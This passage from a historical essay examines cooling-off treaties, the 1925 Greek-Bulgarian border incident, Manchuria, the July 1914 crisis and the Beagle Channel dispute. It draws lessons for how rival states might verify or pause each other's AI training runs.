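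The Netherlands signed the sixth treaty without the clause. Of the later treaties in Bryan's comparison, only Persia's contained it, so six of the twenty had the clause when signed. Bryan reported that most governments preferred not to mention the subject, and that the United States was happy to include the clause or leave it out. He thought the five Central American governments would have signed just as willingly without it.

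The reluctance is understandable, because the Dutch were not arming against the United States and a freeze set off by a quarrel with Washington would have affected mainly their defences against other countries. Bryan had tried to allow for this. A party threatened by a third power could end the freeze for both sides by notifying the other confidentially in writing. According to Bryan, this addressed the only danger anyone had raised in the early discussions.

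It also made the freeze easy to escape. A party decided for itself whether a third power was threatening it, and a great power with several rivals could nearly always say that one was. Nobody had the job of checking whether shipyards had stopped work. The wording left some doubt about mobilisation too. A ban on larger "programs" seems aimed at new ships and bigger armies, and a government might have argued that it could still call up reserves it already had. (The same article does speak of keeping to the military "status quo", which points the other way.)

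None of the six states that accepted the freeze was a serious military rival of the United States, so their signatures provide little evidence about whether real rivals would agree to stop arming during an inquiry.

### Ten days on the Bulgarian border

After the First World War, the League of Nations had a standing Council that could take up a crisis within days. Bulgarian raiders had been crossing into Greece for some time when, on 19 October 1925, Bulgarian border guards killed a Greek officer and a Greek soldier. In the version retold by New Histories (2011), the soldier had run across the border after his dog.

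A cable in the Ashburton Guardian (1925) reported that Bulgaria had expressed regret and proposed a joint investigation on the spot by officers from both countries. Greece instead ordered its troops to occupy the Bulgarian town of Petrich. It also gave Bulgaria 48 hours to apologise, punish those responsible and pay two million francs (just over $80,000), according to Cox's *Greece Invades Bulgaria* (2023). On 23 October more than a thousand Greek troops crossed the border with artillery and aircraft.

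Bulgaria appealed to the League the same day under Article 11 of its Covenant, which covered threats to peace. Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister and president of the Council, at once telegraphed both governments to remind them of their obligations. *League in Action*, a Reuter dispatch, reported that when the Council met in Paris on 26 October, he divided the dispute in two. Both sides had to stop fighting and bring their troops home immediately. The Council could decide later who was to blame and who owed what, since that would take longer to establish.

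The Council unanimously gave the two governments 24 hours to confirm that they had ordered their troops back behind the frontier and 60 hours to complete the withdrawal, both counted from that night, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Quick Action* (1925). The next day the Greek delegate said that his government was trying to reach an agreement in line with the Council's wishes, which Briand called unsatisfactory. Under questioning by Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, the delegate admitted that Greek troops were five miles inside Bulgaria, while the Bulgarians had advanced only a few hundred yards into Greece. *League's Terms*, another press report, describes the exchange.

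British, French and Italian military attachés went to the border from their nearby legations to see what was happening. The Greeks had gone by 29 October. According to some histories, fifty Bulgarians died, but the cable from Sofia in the Nelson Evening Mail lists fifty killed or wounded and eleven missing.

The Council then appointed a commission under Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador to Spain. *Peace in the Balkans* reported that the other members were a French officer, an Italian officer, a Dutch civilian and a Swedish civilian. The attachés stayed at the border in the meantime. Chamberlain announced that the commission could assign responsibility, set an indemnity and suggest ways to prevent another clash. *Greece and Bulgaria*, a report from the same days, adds that both governments had said they were ready to accept the Council's decision.

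The commission reported on 3 December, six and a half weeks after the first shots. (An inquiry that fast would still use up most of the two months left in the suspected training run.) According to Cox, the commission blamed Bulgaria for the original shooting, but blamed Greece much more for invading when it could have gone to the League. After deducting what Bulgaria owed, it set the Greek payment at £45,000, or about $219,000. Greece paid in February 1926.

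Because Briand divided the dispute and the Council demanded withdrawal first, Greece could not improve its position while the commission worked. Greece gave up none of its legal case by leaving, and it later received credit for Bulgaria's share of the blame. A freeze like Bryan's would have helped little, since it would have stopped Greece from enlarging its army but left its troops five miles inside Bulgaria.

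### Why Greece obeyed and Japan did not

A common explanation for the League's success in 1925 is that the great powers agreed and the two parties were weak. *The Relations between the Entente Powers and Greece, 1923-6* (Finney 1993) supports this explanation well. On 16 October, three days before the shooting, the main western European powers had initialled the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's western borders. Finney credits the resulting goodwill with uniting governments against the Greek invasion. Greece had few states it could turn to for support, since its alliance talks with Yugoslavia had broken down in June and Yugoslavia now stayed neutral. Bulgaria depended on reconstruction loans that the League had helped to raise. The Council discussed economic sanctions and a show of force but needed neither.

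The great powers were not united on the Balkans in general. In June, Chamberlain and Briand had invited Mussolini to coordinate policy there with Britain and France. His reply, which Finney calls "vague in the extreme", reached London on 24 October, while Greek troops were inside Bulgaria. Italy could still help stop Greece because that required no wider commitment.

Two years earlier, Italy had occupied the Greek island of Corfu after an Italian general was killed on Greek soil, and Greece had to pay compensation before the Italians would leave. New Histories suggests that Greece took this as a precedent when it made its own demands on Bulgaria. Yet in 1925 Greece was the invader and still had to pay. The difference fits the thesis of the historian James Barros, which Lyons (1966) summarises in *The Corfu Incident of 1923*, that international organisations are only as strong as nations,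 above all the major powers, want them to be.

Manchuria was a harder test of the same article of the League Covenant, again with Briand in the chair. On 18 September 1931 Japanese troops stationed in this region of north-eastern China staged an explosion on a railway, blamed the Chinese and began to occupy the territory. China appealed to the League.

| | Greece and Bulgaria | Japan and China |
|---|---|---|
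| First clash | 19 October 1925 | 18 September 1931 |
| Time allowed for withdrawal | 60 hours | 23 days, from 24 October |
| Council vote | Unanimous | 13 to 1, Japan against |
| Commission's report | 45 days after the clash | Just over a year after the clash |
| Outcome | Greece withdrew and paid | Japan stayed and left the League |

The other powers were united against Japan too, so their agreement cannot explain the difference. The thirteen votes against Japan included those of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and The Spectator's *The League and Manchuria* noted that the American representative, who had no vote, fully supported the Council. But none of these governments was prepared to fight Japan over Manchuria, and Japan had far less reason than Greece to fear their disapproval.

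Article 11 required unanimity, so Japan's vote against the resolution kept it from binding either party, as Lester (1931) explained to the Irish government two days later in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe*. Greece could have blocked the 1925 resolution in the same way, but let it pass because it could not risk defying the powers that backed it.

Japan could also judge for itself when it had to keep its promise to withdraw. The resolution of the League of Nations (1931) recalled Japan's statement that it would do so as rapidly as possible, to the extent that the lives and property of its citizens became safe. Japan's army bombed the city of Chinchow on 8 October, about a week after Japan had accepted an earlier resolution containing that assurance, and captured Tsitsihar in November. The army in Manchuria had begun the fighting without orders from Tokyo, so it is doubtful whether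 the civilian government could have kept the promise even if it had wanted to.

Lester, Ireland's delegate in Geneva, was still hopeful in late October. He thought the League had already prevented a war and that its prestige would rise tremendously if Japan withdrew. The 16 November deadline passed with Japanese troops still advancing. In December the Council appointed a commission under Lord Lytton, which set out in February 1932. Its task, according to *The League of Nations starts its conciliation machinery*, was to inform the League rather than work out a final settlement. A year later the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 to call for Japanese withdrawal, and the Japanese delegation walked out.

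Greece may have obeyed because it was weak, but it also had little to lose by leaving Petrich alone, whereas the Japanese army wanted Manchuria and already held much of it. Because Greece had both reasons to obey, the 1925 case alone cannot show which mattered more. Dogger Bank suggests that the stakes matter independently of strength. Nobody could have forced Russia to accept the inquiry of 1904 or to pay afterwards, and it did both when it had a larger war to fight elsewhere.

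## July 1914: arbitration offered after mobilisation

In the last week of July 1914, Serbia and Russia each proposed sending the dispute between Serbia and Austria-Hungary to The Hague. Armies were already mobilising, and the Hague treaties did not require anyone to stop them.

### What the governments had agreed beforehand

The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* lists the rulers of Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia and Serbia among its parties. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called the first Hague conference in 1899, and it created the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Despite its name, the court is a list of arbitrators from which two governments can form a tribunal if both want one. Germany had opposed making arbitration compulsory, and it remained voluntary, so Austria-Hungary could refuse a tribunal in 1914 without breaking the treaty.

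Under Article 7 of the Convention, accepting mediation cannot interrupt, delay or hinder "mobilization or other measures of preparation for war" unless the parties agree otherwise. If mediation begins after the fighting has started, the fighting may continue. This rule made mediation easier to accept, since governments might never have agreed to a mediator if doing so meant halting their armies. But it also meant that in July 1914 any government that wanted its opponent to stop mobilising had to negotiate this separately, by telegraph, within a few days.

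### Seven offers in eight days

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot dead the heir to the Austrian throne, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, in Sarajevo. In early July Germany promised to support Austria in whatever it did about Serbia. On 23 July Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands, including that Austrian officials take part in the murder investigation in Serbia. Russia regarded itself as Serbia's protector and was allied with France.

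*Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) presents the telegrams between the Tsar and his cousin Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany alongside the military orders of the same days. The sequence below also includes the other offers.

| Date | Offer | Military steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Serbia offers to go to The Hague or the great powers | Serbia and Austria mobilise; Russia decides on its first measures | Austria breaks off relations |
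| 26 July | Britain proposes a conference of four powers | First reports of Russian mobilisation reach Berlin | Germany refuses |
| 28 July | The Kaiser suggests that Austria halt at Belgrade | Austria declares war on Serbia | Austria does not agree |
| 29 July | The Tsar suggests The Hague | Austria shells Belgrade; Russia mobilises against Austria | The Kaiser ignores the suggestion |
| 30 July | Russia offers to stop preparing if Austria drops some demands | Russia orders general mobilisation | Germany says Austria cannot accept |
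| 31 July | The Tsar gives his word not to attack during talks | Austria orders general mobilisation | Germany demands that Russia demobilise |
| 1 August | The Tsar asks Germany for the same guarantee | Germany and France mobilise | Germany declares war on Russia |

The governments soon published selections of documents to show that others were to blame, so these need careful reading. In the Russian Government's *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), a telegram from Vienna dated 28 July reports that Austria has ordered general mobilisation, and the foreign minister's later summary places that news before Russia's order. Austria actually ordered general mobilisation on 31 July, a day after Russia. In the subtitle of *The German White-Book* (1914), the German Foreign Office accuses Russia and its ruler of betraying Germany's confidence.

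### Serbia offers The Hague

The Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, delivered his government's reply in person at 5.45 p.m. on 25 July, according to his telegram in the World War I Document Archive. Serbia accepted most of the demands, wholly or with qualifications, and asked for evidence against the people Austria had accused, but it refused to let Austrian officials investigate on its territory. According to Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply*, Serbia offered to submit the matter to the Hague tribunal, or to the powers involved in a 1909 declaration on its relations with Austria, if Austria was still dissatisfied.

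The Austrian minister told Pašić that he would have to compare the reply with his instructions, and at 6.30 he sent a note rejecting it. Two days earlier he had told the Serbs he would leave unless they accepted every demand, so a reply that proposed arbitration on even one point was bound to fail.

Austria's stated reason was that it no longer believed Serbian promises, and an agreement to obey an arbitrator would have been another such promise. After a crisis in 1909 Serbia had promised to be a good neighbour, but in Austria's view it had kept encouraging agitation among the empire's Slavs. The introduction to the Austrian government's collection, reproduced in CIDOM's *Austro Hungarian red book* (2015), describes Serbia's policy as "ostensible compliance" meant to deceive the great powers while the agitation continued. The German Foreign Office likewise called Serbia's reply an attempt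 to escape through "procrastination and new negotiations".

The suspicion had some basis. Gavin writes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that senior Serbian officials knew of the plot and were complicit, especially the head of intelligence, known as Apis. So the demand Serbia refused was the one most likely to expose them. A neutral commission with access to Serbian officials might have learned as much as Austrian police could, with less humiliation for Serbia. Austria showed no interest in any arrangement like this.

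It showed none because many in Vienna wanted the war. Gavin describes a faction under the chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, that meant to crush Serbia for good, and an ultimatum that any sovereign state would have struggled to accept. The preface to H.M. Stationery Office's *Collected Diplomatic Documents Relating to the Outbreak of the European War* (1915) goes further, arguing that Austria had decided war was unavoidable and should come at once. This is a wartime British government text, but the minister's instructions support its claim. Even a favourable ruling from an arbitrator disappoints a government set on war, because the ruling removes the reason for fighting.

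The offer also travelled slowly. Pašić's reply did not reach the Russian foreign ministry until 27 July. The Kaiser read it on the morning of the 28th, and Austria declared war on Serbia later that day.

### Grey's conference

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wanted Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which had no direct stake in Serbia, to step in together. According to Austria-Forum's *The First World War*, he first suggested this on 24 July and asked Austria to extend its deadline. On 26 July he proposed that the German, French and Italian ambassadors meet in London with him in the chair.

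France and Italy agreed. Germany replied that it could not call Austria before "a European tribunal" over Serbia. It was willing to mediate between Austria and Russia, but it regarded the Serbian question as Austria's own business. Such mediation could not work, because Russia would be satisfied only if the talks covered what Austria would do to Serbia.

The French ambassador in Berlin then proposed a vaguer formula, under which the four powers would only advise against any action that might make things worse. He pointed out that the four included members of both alliances, so neither side could gang up on the other. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, refused that too. Two days later in Paris, the German ambassador explained that the words "conference" and "arbitration" alarmed Austria. The French prime minister, René Viviani, answered that they could easily find another word.

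Austria had reason to expect a bad result from such a conference. Britain and France both thought the Serbian reply was conciliatory. Grey considered it a possible basis for a settlement, so the conference would have begun from the document that Austria had just rejected.

Russia accepted the plan but worried about delay. On 28 July its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, asked Britain to mediate immediately and insisted that Austria suspend its operations against Serbia in the meantime. Otherwise, he wrote, mediation would only let the question drag on while Austria crushed Serbia. Article 7 had not provided for such a standstill.

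### "Halt in Belgrade"

When the Kaiser finally read Serbia's reply, he concluded that it had removed every reason for war. He proposed that Austria occupy territory around Belgrade, the Serbian capital, until Serbia had kept its promises. This was a good answer to Austria's distrust, because Serbia would lose valuable territory if it cheated. The weakness was that Austria, the accuser, would also decide when to return the territory.

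Žukas writes that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not pass the Kaiser's full message on to Vienna and left out the Kaiser's view that war was no longer justified. It is still an open question whether Austria ignored the Kaiser's advice or never clearly received it.

The idea remained under discussion for three more days. In the 31 July version, Austria would stop at Belgrade and negotiate with Russia while Russia suspended its military preparations. Of all the proposals made that week, it came nearest to a mutual standstill. Austria would have given up little militarily, since its army did not invade Serbia until 12 August. But the plan would have left Serbia's army undefeated, which Conrad did not want. After hearing that Russia was mobilising fully, Emperor Franz Joseph told the Kaiser that he saw no room left for diplomacy.

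Russia had trouble believing Austria's promises as well. Austria repeatedly declared that it wanted no Serbian territory. But the preface published by H.M. Stationery Office shows that its foreign minister, Count Berchtold, kept changing the terms. On 24 July he wanted only to preserve the status quo. On the 25th he mentioned an indemnity and said Austria would take extreme measures to enforce its demands. By the 27th the promise held only if other powers stayed out of the war. Even if Austria kept the promise, a defeated Serbia inside its old borders might have been unable to defy Austria again.

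### The Tsar's word

At 8.20 p.m. on 29 July the Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser to complain that the German ambassador's tone did not match the Kaiser's friendly messages. In one sentence he also suggested handing the Austro-Serbian problem over to the "Hague conference". No conference was sitting at The Hague, and the Tsar did not propose arbitrators, a question for them to answer, or a halt to any army. The Kaiser's reply, printed in *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, defended the ambassador and warned against Russian mobilisation. Neither the reply nor the German Foreign Office's narrative of the exchange mentions The Hague.

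The Tsar's offer of arbitration was so brief that it would have been easy to overlook even in a calmer week. He sent it while his generals were pressing him to mobilise. According to Žukas, he had signed an order for general mobilisation early that day. He cancelled it in the evening, within twenty minutes of receiving a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered mobilisation against Austria alone. The next day Sazonov persuaded him to sign the general order again.

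On 30 July Sazonov also dictated a formula to the German ambassador. Russia would stop its military preparations if Austria recognised that the dispute concerned all of Europe and dropped the demands that violated Serbia's sovereignty. Jagow replied that Austria could not possibly accept. At Britain's suggestion Sazonov revised the text on the 31st. Russia now undertook to "maintain her waiting attitude" if Austria halted its troops and let the great powers examine what satisfaction Serbia owed it. The new terms were milder towards Austria, but Russia no longer offered to stop its preparations.

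The Tsar also distinguished between mobilising and attacking in his telegram of 31 July. He wrote that it was "technically impossible" to stop the preparations, but gave his solemn word that his troops would take no provocative action while the talks with Austria lasted.

There is no evidence that he was lying. Berlin still had several reasons to discount what he said.

Russian officers had already given their word twice that week. On 27 July the war minister assured the German military attaché, on his honour, that Russia had called up no reserves and no horses. On the 29th the chief of the general staff repeated this on his honour as an officer and offered to put it in writing. The attaché had information that reservists were reporting for duty in Warsaw and Vilna, and told Berlin he thought the general was trying to mislead them. The same day, Russia officially notified Germany that it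 had mobilised four military districts. The Tsar then told the Kaiser that his government had decided on these measures five days earlier. He seems to have meant to reassure the Kaiser that the measures were defensive, but a suspicious reader would take the message as confirmation that Russia had been preparing throughout the talks.

The Tsar had also cast doubt on his own control of events by predicting in his first telegram that he would soon be "overwhelmed by the pressure forced upon me" and driven to extreme measures. This was honest, but it gave the Kaiser reason to wonder whether the Tsar could hold the Russian army to his word.

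The biggest difficulty was that the Tsar's promise ruled out an attack during the talks but allowed Russia to finish mobilising. It therefore fails the first of the four tests set out earlier, whether preparations have stopped. If the talks broke down, Germany would face a fully mobilised Russia that was no longer bound by the promise. German leaders could fully believe the telegram and still conclude that waiting would leave them worse off.

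### Why Germany would not give the same guarantee

At midnight on 31 July the German ambassador gave Russia twelve hours to begin demobilising, against Austria as well as Germany. Sazonov asked whether this meant war. The ambassador said no, but that they were very near it. Russia did not answer. About two hours after the deadline, the Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser that he understood why Germany had to mobilise. He asked for the same guarantee he had given the Kaiser, that mobilisation did not mean war and that they would go on negotiating.

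The request sounded fair because it treated the two armies alike, but their plans were very different. A mobilised Russian army could wait behind its frontier. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia and, as Gavin explains, planned to defeat France quickly and then move its forces east by rail before Russia was ready. That plan depended on mobilising faster than either opponent, and Germany would have lost this advantage if its army had mobilised and then waited.

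The German government had told Russia as much on 26 July, when it warned in a declaration that Russian preparations would force Germany to mobilise and that "mobilization means war." For Germany this was almost literally true. The Kaiser ordered mobilisation at 5 p.m. on 1 August, and German troops were crossing the bridges into Luxembourg early the next morning.

France tried to make its restraint visible to Germany. It pulled its troops back several kilometres from the German border, and when it mobilised on 1 August, Viviani told the German ambassador that this need not lead to war. The withdrawal was a real concession because it exposed French territory, but Germany's plan called for an attack on France whatever France did.

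The German ambassador delivered the declaration of war in St Petersburg at 7.10 that evening. The text contained two alternative wordings, one that Russia had refused the German demand and the other, in brackets, that Russia had not considered it necessary to answer. Somebody had apparently prepared both in advance and forgotten to delete one.

### What the historians dispute

Historians disagree about whether Germany's offers were sincere, and Žukas traces how opinion has changed. Luigi Albertini, writing in the mid-twentieth century, treated the telegrams as part of a real effort to resolve the crisis. Fritz Fischer, whose work from 1961 onwards put most of the blame on Germany, called the Kaiser's efforts theatre meant to make Russia look like the aggressor. Gordon Martel still takes a similar view of Bethmann's motives. Christopher Clark describes the telegrams as messages shaped by both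 foreign ministries, which could delay decisions but not change them. Sean McMeekin places more of the blame on the Russian leadership around the Tsar.

The two rulers' behaviour suggests that they were at least partly sincere. The Tsar cancelled a general mobilisation because of a telegram, and the Kaiser tried to stop Austria at Belgrade. But neither controlled his own government well enough to make his decision last.

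Another dispute is whether governments that did not want war lost control once mobilisation began, as a popular account of 1914 holds. The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged this account in an article on the meaning of mobilisation. He accepted that German mobilisation meant war, but argued that the political leaders knew this at the time. In his view, Russia's leaders ordered general mobilisation because they had come to think war was unavoidable, and they understood how Germany would respond.

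The Russian documents give Trachtenberg considerable support. On 29 July, the German ambassador warned that Germany would mobilise if Russia did not stop. Sazonov understood the warning, but telegraphed Paris that Russia could not comply and would have to speed up its own preparations and assume that war was "probably inevitable". If Trachtenberg is right, an institution that merely explained each side's war plans to the other would have achieved little in the last three days.

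Other scholars emphasise longer-term shifts in power. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border, and German planners feared that they would lose their advantage in speed within a few years. Gavin summarises the argument that Germany saw its window closing and was therefore more willing to risk war in 1914. This is the position of the declining side in Powell's model. An arbitrator could have settled the Serbian question without reducing Germany's fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917.

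Jack Levy and William Mulligan have examined the same shift from the Russian side. A rising state usually does best by giving way until it is stronger, so Russia's firmness needs explaining. Sazonov's telegrams suggest that Russia stood firm partly because he expected an Austrian victory over Serbia to give Austria "a dominant position in the Balkans", so waiting would have harmed Russia too. Each side thought time would favour the other in the region it cared about most.

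A different criticism of Grey is that his conference plan encouraged Russia to mobilise. According to a telegram from the Russian ambassador in London on 25 July, Grey had told the German ambassador that Austrian mobilisation must lead to Russian mobilisation. He then proposed that, once both were under way, Germany, France, Italy and Britain should refrain from mobilising and offer their good offices. Grey also told the Germans that he could not press Russia to be conciliatory. Sazonov could reasonably infer that Russia could mobilise without losing British goodwill or the conference.

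The plan looked lopsided to the German government because Germany would have to hold back its army, whose main advantage was speed, while Russia used the time to make up for its slowness, its main disadvantage. The standstill was also oddly designed, since it covered the mediators but exempted the two states in dispute.

Grey probably made mobilisation look less risky to a Russian government already inclined towards it, but the charge goes too far if it makes him responsible for Russia's decision. By the Tsar's account, Russia chose its first measures on the day of that telegram, and it did not openly mobilise against Austria until Austria had declared war on Serbia. Grey was also predicting what Russia would do more than approving it.

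### Whether a binding treaty would have held

Even if the great powers and Serbia had signed a treaty before 1914 that made arbitration compulsory and froze all armies during the hearing, Austria would probably have refused to apply it. Austria regarded the murder of its heir and the future of its Slav provinces as matters of honour and survival, which arbitration treaties of the time usually exempted. It would have been reluctant to sign a treaty without that exemption.

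Germany's conduct that same week suggests that a legal duty alone would not have restrained it either. The great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in a treaty of 1839. On 29 July Germany learned through its ambassador in London that Britain would find it very hard to stay out of a general war. That evening Bethmann offered to respect the Netherlands and annex no French territory in Europe if Britain remained neutral, which implied that he expected German troops to march through Belgium. They invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. Germany had broken a binding treaty even though it had good reason to expect a world power to enforce it.

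An earlier promise to arbitrate might still have influenced Germany. German leaders cared a great deal about who appeared to have started the war, whichever historian is right about their motives. Italy, an ally of Germany and Austria, stayed neutral in August on the ground that its allies were not fighting a defensive war. If Austria had openly broken a promise to arbitrate, Germany would have found it harder to present Russia as the aggressor, and Bethmann might have passed on the Kaiser's message of 28 July in full.

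Any such effect would have had to come between the evening of 25 July and midday on the 28th, when Austria had not yet declared war and Russia had not openly mobilised. The Kaiser was about to decide that the Serbian reply was good enough. A standing body with the right to call for an immediate halt, as the League Council did over Petrich eleven years later, would have had a chance to intervene in those two and a half days. Nobody had that right in 1914. Governments spent the time asking one another whether a conference was acceptable, and a Serbian telegram took two days to reach St Petersburg.

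By 31 July, even a good mechanism would have struggled to be fair to both sides. If every army had halted where it stood, Germany would have kept its advantage in speed and lost only the days Russia had already gained by starting early. If Russia had been free to continue, Germany's plan would have failed before any fighting began. Sending the Russian reservists home would have suited Germany best, but if the talks had then broken down, Russia would have had to mobilise again from further behind. An arbitrator would have needed rules, set before the crisis, on whether armies could continue mobilising or had to halt or demobilise, and observers at the railway junctions to check compliance.

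### How far the railway analogy reaches

Writers on new military technology often use 1914 as a warning, arguing that railways left diplomats too little time. Gavin, writing in a collection on cyber conflict, advises caution about the analogy because historians have contested much of the history behind it, including the idea that mobilisation timetables caused the war. He thinks the great powers fought because of their ambitions and fears. Railways may have encouraged governments to gamble by making a short, decisive war seem possible.

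Railways were large, expensive and visible. A general staff could count a rival's tracks and rolling stock in peacetime, and once troops were moving, it was clear whose they were and where they were going. Gavin points out that outsiders can see far less of a cyber capability. Most of its value lies in software and skilled people, it can switch between civilian and military uses unnoticed, and its owner can adapt it during a conflict. An opponent can therefore learn little about it by counting equipment, which is the basis of much arms control.

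A large AI data centre is about as visible as a railway, but the work inside it is as hard to observe as a cyber capability. In July 1914 German officers rightly suspected that Russia was mobilising, and they had reports from particular towns to support the suspicion. A government worried about a rival's training run may have only an electricity reading, which makes both false alarms and successful concealment more likely than in 1914.

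Gavin does see one useful parallel in how few institutions Europe had. Railways had shortened the time for decisions, but governments had no regular place to explain their intentions or negotiate a stand-down. They often did not know what their own allies and generals were planning. He suggests bodies like the United Nations, NATO and a national security council might have kept the July crisis from becoming a world war, even without resolving the underlying rivalries.

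## The Beagle Channel, 1971–1984

Argentina and Chile had a compulsory arbitration treaty, which the great powers lacked in 1914. They used it in a dispute over three islands, and the judges ruled unanimously. Less than two years later, the two countries were close to war over the same islands.

### Three islands and a treaty of 1902

Picton, Nueva and Lennox are small, barren islands near the southern tip of South America. The Boundary Treaty of 1881 gave Chile all the islands south of the Beagle Channel, a narrow passage between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and gave Argentina those in the Atlantic east of Tierra del Fuego. The treaty did not specify where the channel ends. According to Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, Chile thought it continued east past the three islands, which would put them on its southern side. Argentina thought it turned south along the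 larger island of Navarino, which would put them in the Atlantic.

In 1881 a coastal state controlled only three miles of sea, so the islands were worth little. By the 1970s the law of the sea was moving towards giving coastal states economic rights up to 200 miles offshore, and both governments believed there was oil nearby. Owning the islands could also strengthen either country's claim to part of Antarctica.

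A 1902 treaty between Argentina and Chile made the British Crown their permanent arbitrator. In 1967 Chile noted that both sides had fully carried out the Crown's 1966 award on part of the Andean frontier, published in the United Nations' *Argentine-Chile Frontier Case* (1966). But five attempts to bring the Beagle dispute to arbitration failed between 1915 and 1964. In December 1967 Chile invoked the 1902 treaty unilaterally. Argentina answered that the two countries had never agreed that the treaty covered this dispute, and they did not sign an arbitration agreement until 22 July 1971.

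Britain appointed five judges of the International Court of Justice, who sat in a personal capacity. Under the agreement, which appears in the United Nations' *Dispute between Argentina and Chile concerning the Beagle Channel* (1977), the Crown could approve or reject the judges' decision but not change it. The award would be legally binding and could be appealed only as the 1902 treaty allowed. The tribunal would continue until it was satisfied that both sides had carried out the award. Both governments cooperated during the case, and in March 1976 the judges toured the islands on a Chilean naval ship and then an Argentine one.

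### What the award gave each side

The award, which Britain announced on 2 May 1977, gave Chile all three islands. The boundary ran roughly down the middle of the channel, so Argentina secured the waters along its own shore and the islets on its side of the line. This mattered because Chile had at times claimed the whole channel.

The judges relied mainly on the wording of the 1881 treaty. They thought its negotiators were unlikely to have written "to the south of" a channel if they meant one that itself turned south. Chile had also acted openly as the islands' owner for years without an Argentine response, which the judges treated as supporting evidence. They gave both countries nine months to carry out the decision.

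A military junta took power in Argentina in 1976, five years after an earlier government had signed the arbitration agreement. The agreement contained no exception for vital interests, but *De la Crisis del Beagle al Acta de Montevideo de 1979* (Alles, 2011) quotes the junta's foreign minister as saying, soon after the award arrived, that no commitment obliged a country to comply with something that affected its vital interests.

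In December 1977 Argentina apparently offered to concede the three islands if Chile would share ownership of three others further south, which had not been part of the case. Chile refused. On 25 January 1978, about a week before the nine months ran out, Argentina declared the award void.

### Who decides whether an award is void

Argentina made six categories of complaint in its declaration of nullity, reproduced in *Declaración de Nulidad Argentina al Laudo de su Majestad Británica de 1977* (2010). It said the judges had distorted its arguments, ruled on questions outside the case, contradicted themselves, misinterpreted the 1881 treaty, made geographical and historical errors, and favoured Chile when weighing the evidence.

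Most of these complaints amount to saying that the judges were wrong. A losing party can nearly always say that, and Argentina had agreed that there would be no ordinary appeal. The complaint about questions outside the case was more serious, because arbitrators have only the powers the parties give them. The agreement limited the case to a six-sided area nicknamed the "Hammer". The judges did comment in their reasoning on islands further south and on the Strait of Magellan, where Argentina and Chile had other disagreements, and those comments would have helped Chile later. But the award's formal decision covers only the Hammer.

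Chile replied the next day that it had fully accepted the award and would not renegotiate what the award had settled. It offered to take the remaining differences to the International Court of Justice. A 1972 treaty, which Argentina had originally proposed, required both countries to take disputes they could not resolve directly to the Court. Argentina insisted on direct talks. When Chile suggested the Court again that November, Argentina responded unofficially that going there would be a cause for war.

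The advance commitment had produced a decision and given Chile a strong legal position, but nobody had the means to make Argentina comply. Britain's role was to approve the award, and the judges could only ask for reports on what each side was doing to carry it out. The award also made Chile less flexible. According to Laudy, Chile would have preferred going to the Court alone, which it knew probably meant war, to giving up any part of the islands. Argentina would not settle without getting some part of them. A ruling between AI rivals could have the same result if the loser can declare it void and continue its training run.

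### Mobilisation and the planned landing

In February 1978 the two presidents, Jorge Videla of Argentina and Augusto Pinochet of Chile, met at Puerto Montt and set up joint commissions to negotiate. They agreed that neither country would take any action during the talks that might support a later boundary claim, and told their authorities in the south to avoid provocations. But they set no limit on troops or weapons, and both countries stepped up their military preparations as the talks faltered. When the boundary commission's six months ran out at the end of October, both sides began full-scale mobilisation.

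Chile then proposed mediation, and Argentina accepted. On 12 December the foreign ministers, Hernán Cubillos of Chile and Carlos Pastor of Argentina, met in Buenos Aires and agreed within minutes to ask Pope John Paul II to mediate. Videla approved the choice, but later that day, while the Chileans were preparing the documents, Pastor telephoned to say that the junta had stripped Videla of his authority.

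Over the following week Argentina apparently completed its plans to invade the islands. According to one report cited by Laudy, it had planned to land on 22 December, but bad weather delayed the landing by 24 hours. On the morning of the 23rd the Pope told both governments that he was sending an envoy.

Pope John Paul II nearly waited longer to intervene. The Vatican's ambassador in Buenos Aires had already warned him of the invasion plan, but the Pope seems to have believed that Argentina would not attack before Christmas. Around 19 December, George Landau, the American ambassador to Chile, learned from US intelligence that an attack was imminent and urged the Vatican to act at once.

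### The Act of Montevideo

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, arrived on 26 December and crossed the Andes four times in the following days. Argentina at first demanded that any mediation treat the award as void and start from the principle that Chile had no place in the Atlantic, but Chile refused. On 5 January the junta accepted papal mediation, and three days later the foreign ministers signed the Act of Montevideo.

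In the Act, both governments asked the Vatican to mediate and promised to consider its ideas, but neither promised to accept them. Argentina therefore did not risk another binding defeat, and Chile did not have to disown the award.

Samoré had kept military questions out of the talks, fearing that Argentine hardliners would reject the whole agreement. But he also thought that mediation could not survive with two armies facing each other, because the slightest provocation could start a war. When the ministers arrived in Montevideo to sign, he showed them an extra undertaking that both states would renounce force, avoid measures that might "impair harmony in any sector", and return gradually to their military positions of early 1977. The Argentines deliberated at length and accepted.

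Early 1977 was a shrewd baseline because it came before the award and the build-up that followed. The two armies would have to undo their preparations, whereas Bryan's clause would only have frozen them and the Tsar's promise let them continue. By the four tests of a late promise, the undertaking did well on reversing preparations but poorly on observation and penalties, since it provided for no inspectors and no penalty for a breach. It also set no timetable for the "gradual" return. Argentina made the promise more public the next day by sending both texts to the UN Security Council (United Nations, *Carta de fecha 9 de enero de 1979 dirigida al Presidente*, 1979).

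### Why the late promise was believed

Chile could accept without much trust in Argentina. It already controlled the islands, so a quiet stalemate suited it, and every Argentine unit that went home made a surprise landing harder. Argentina kept its claim and could mobilise again if the talks failed. Neither country seems to have feared that its rival would soon be much stronger, as Germany had feared Russia would be.

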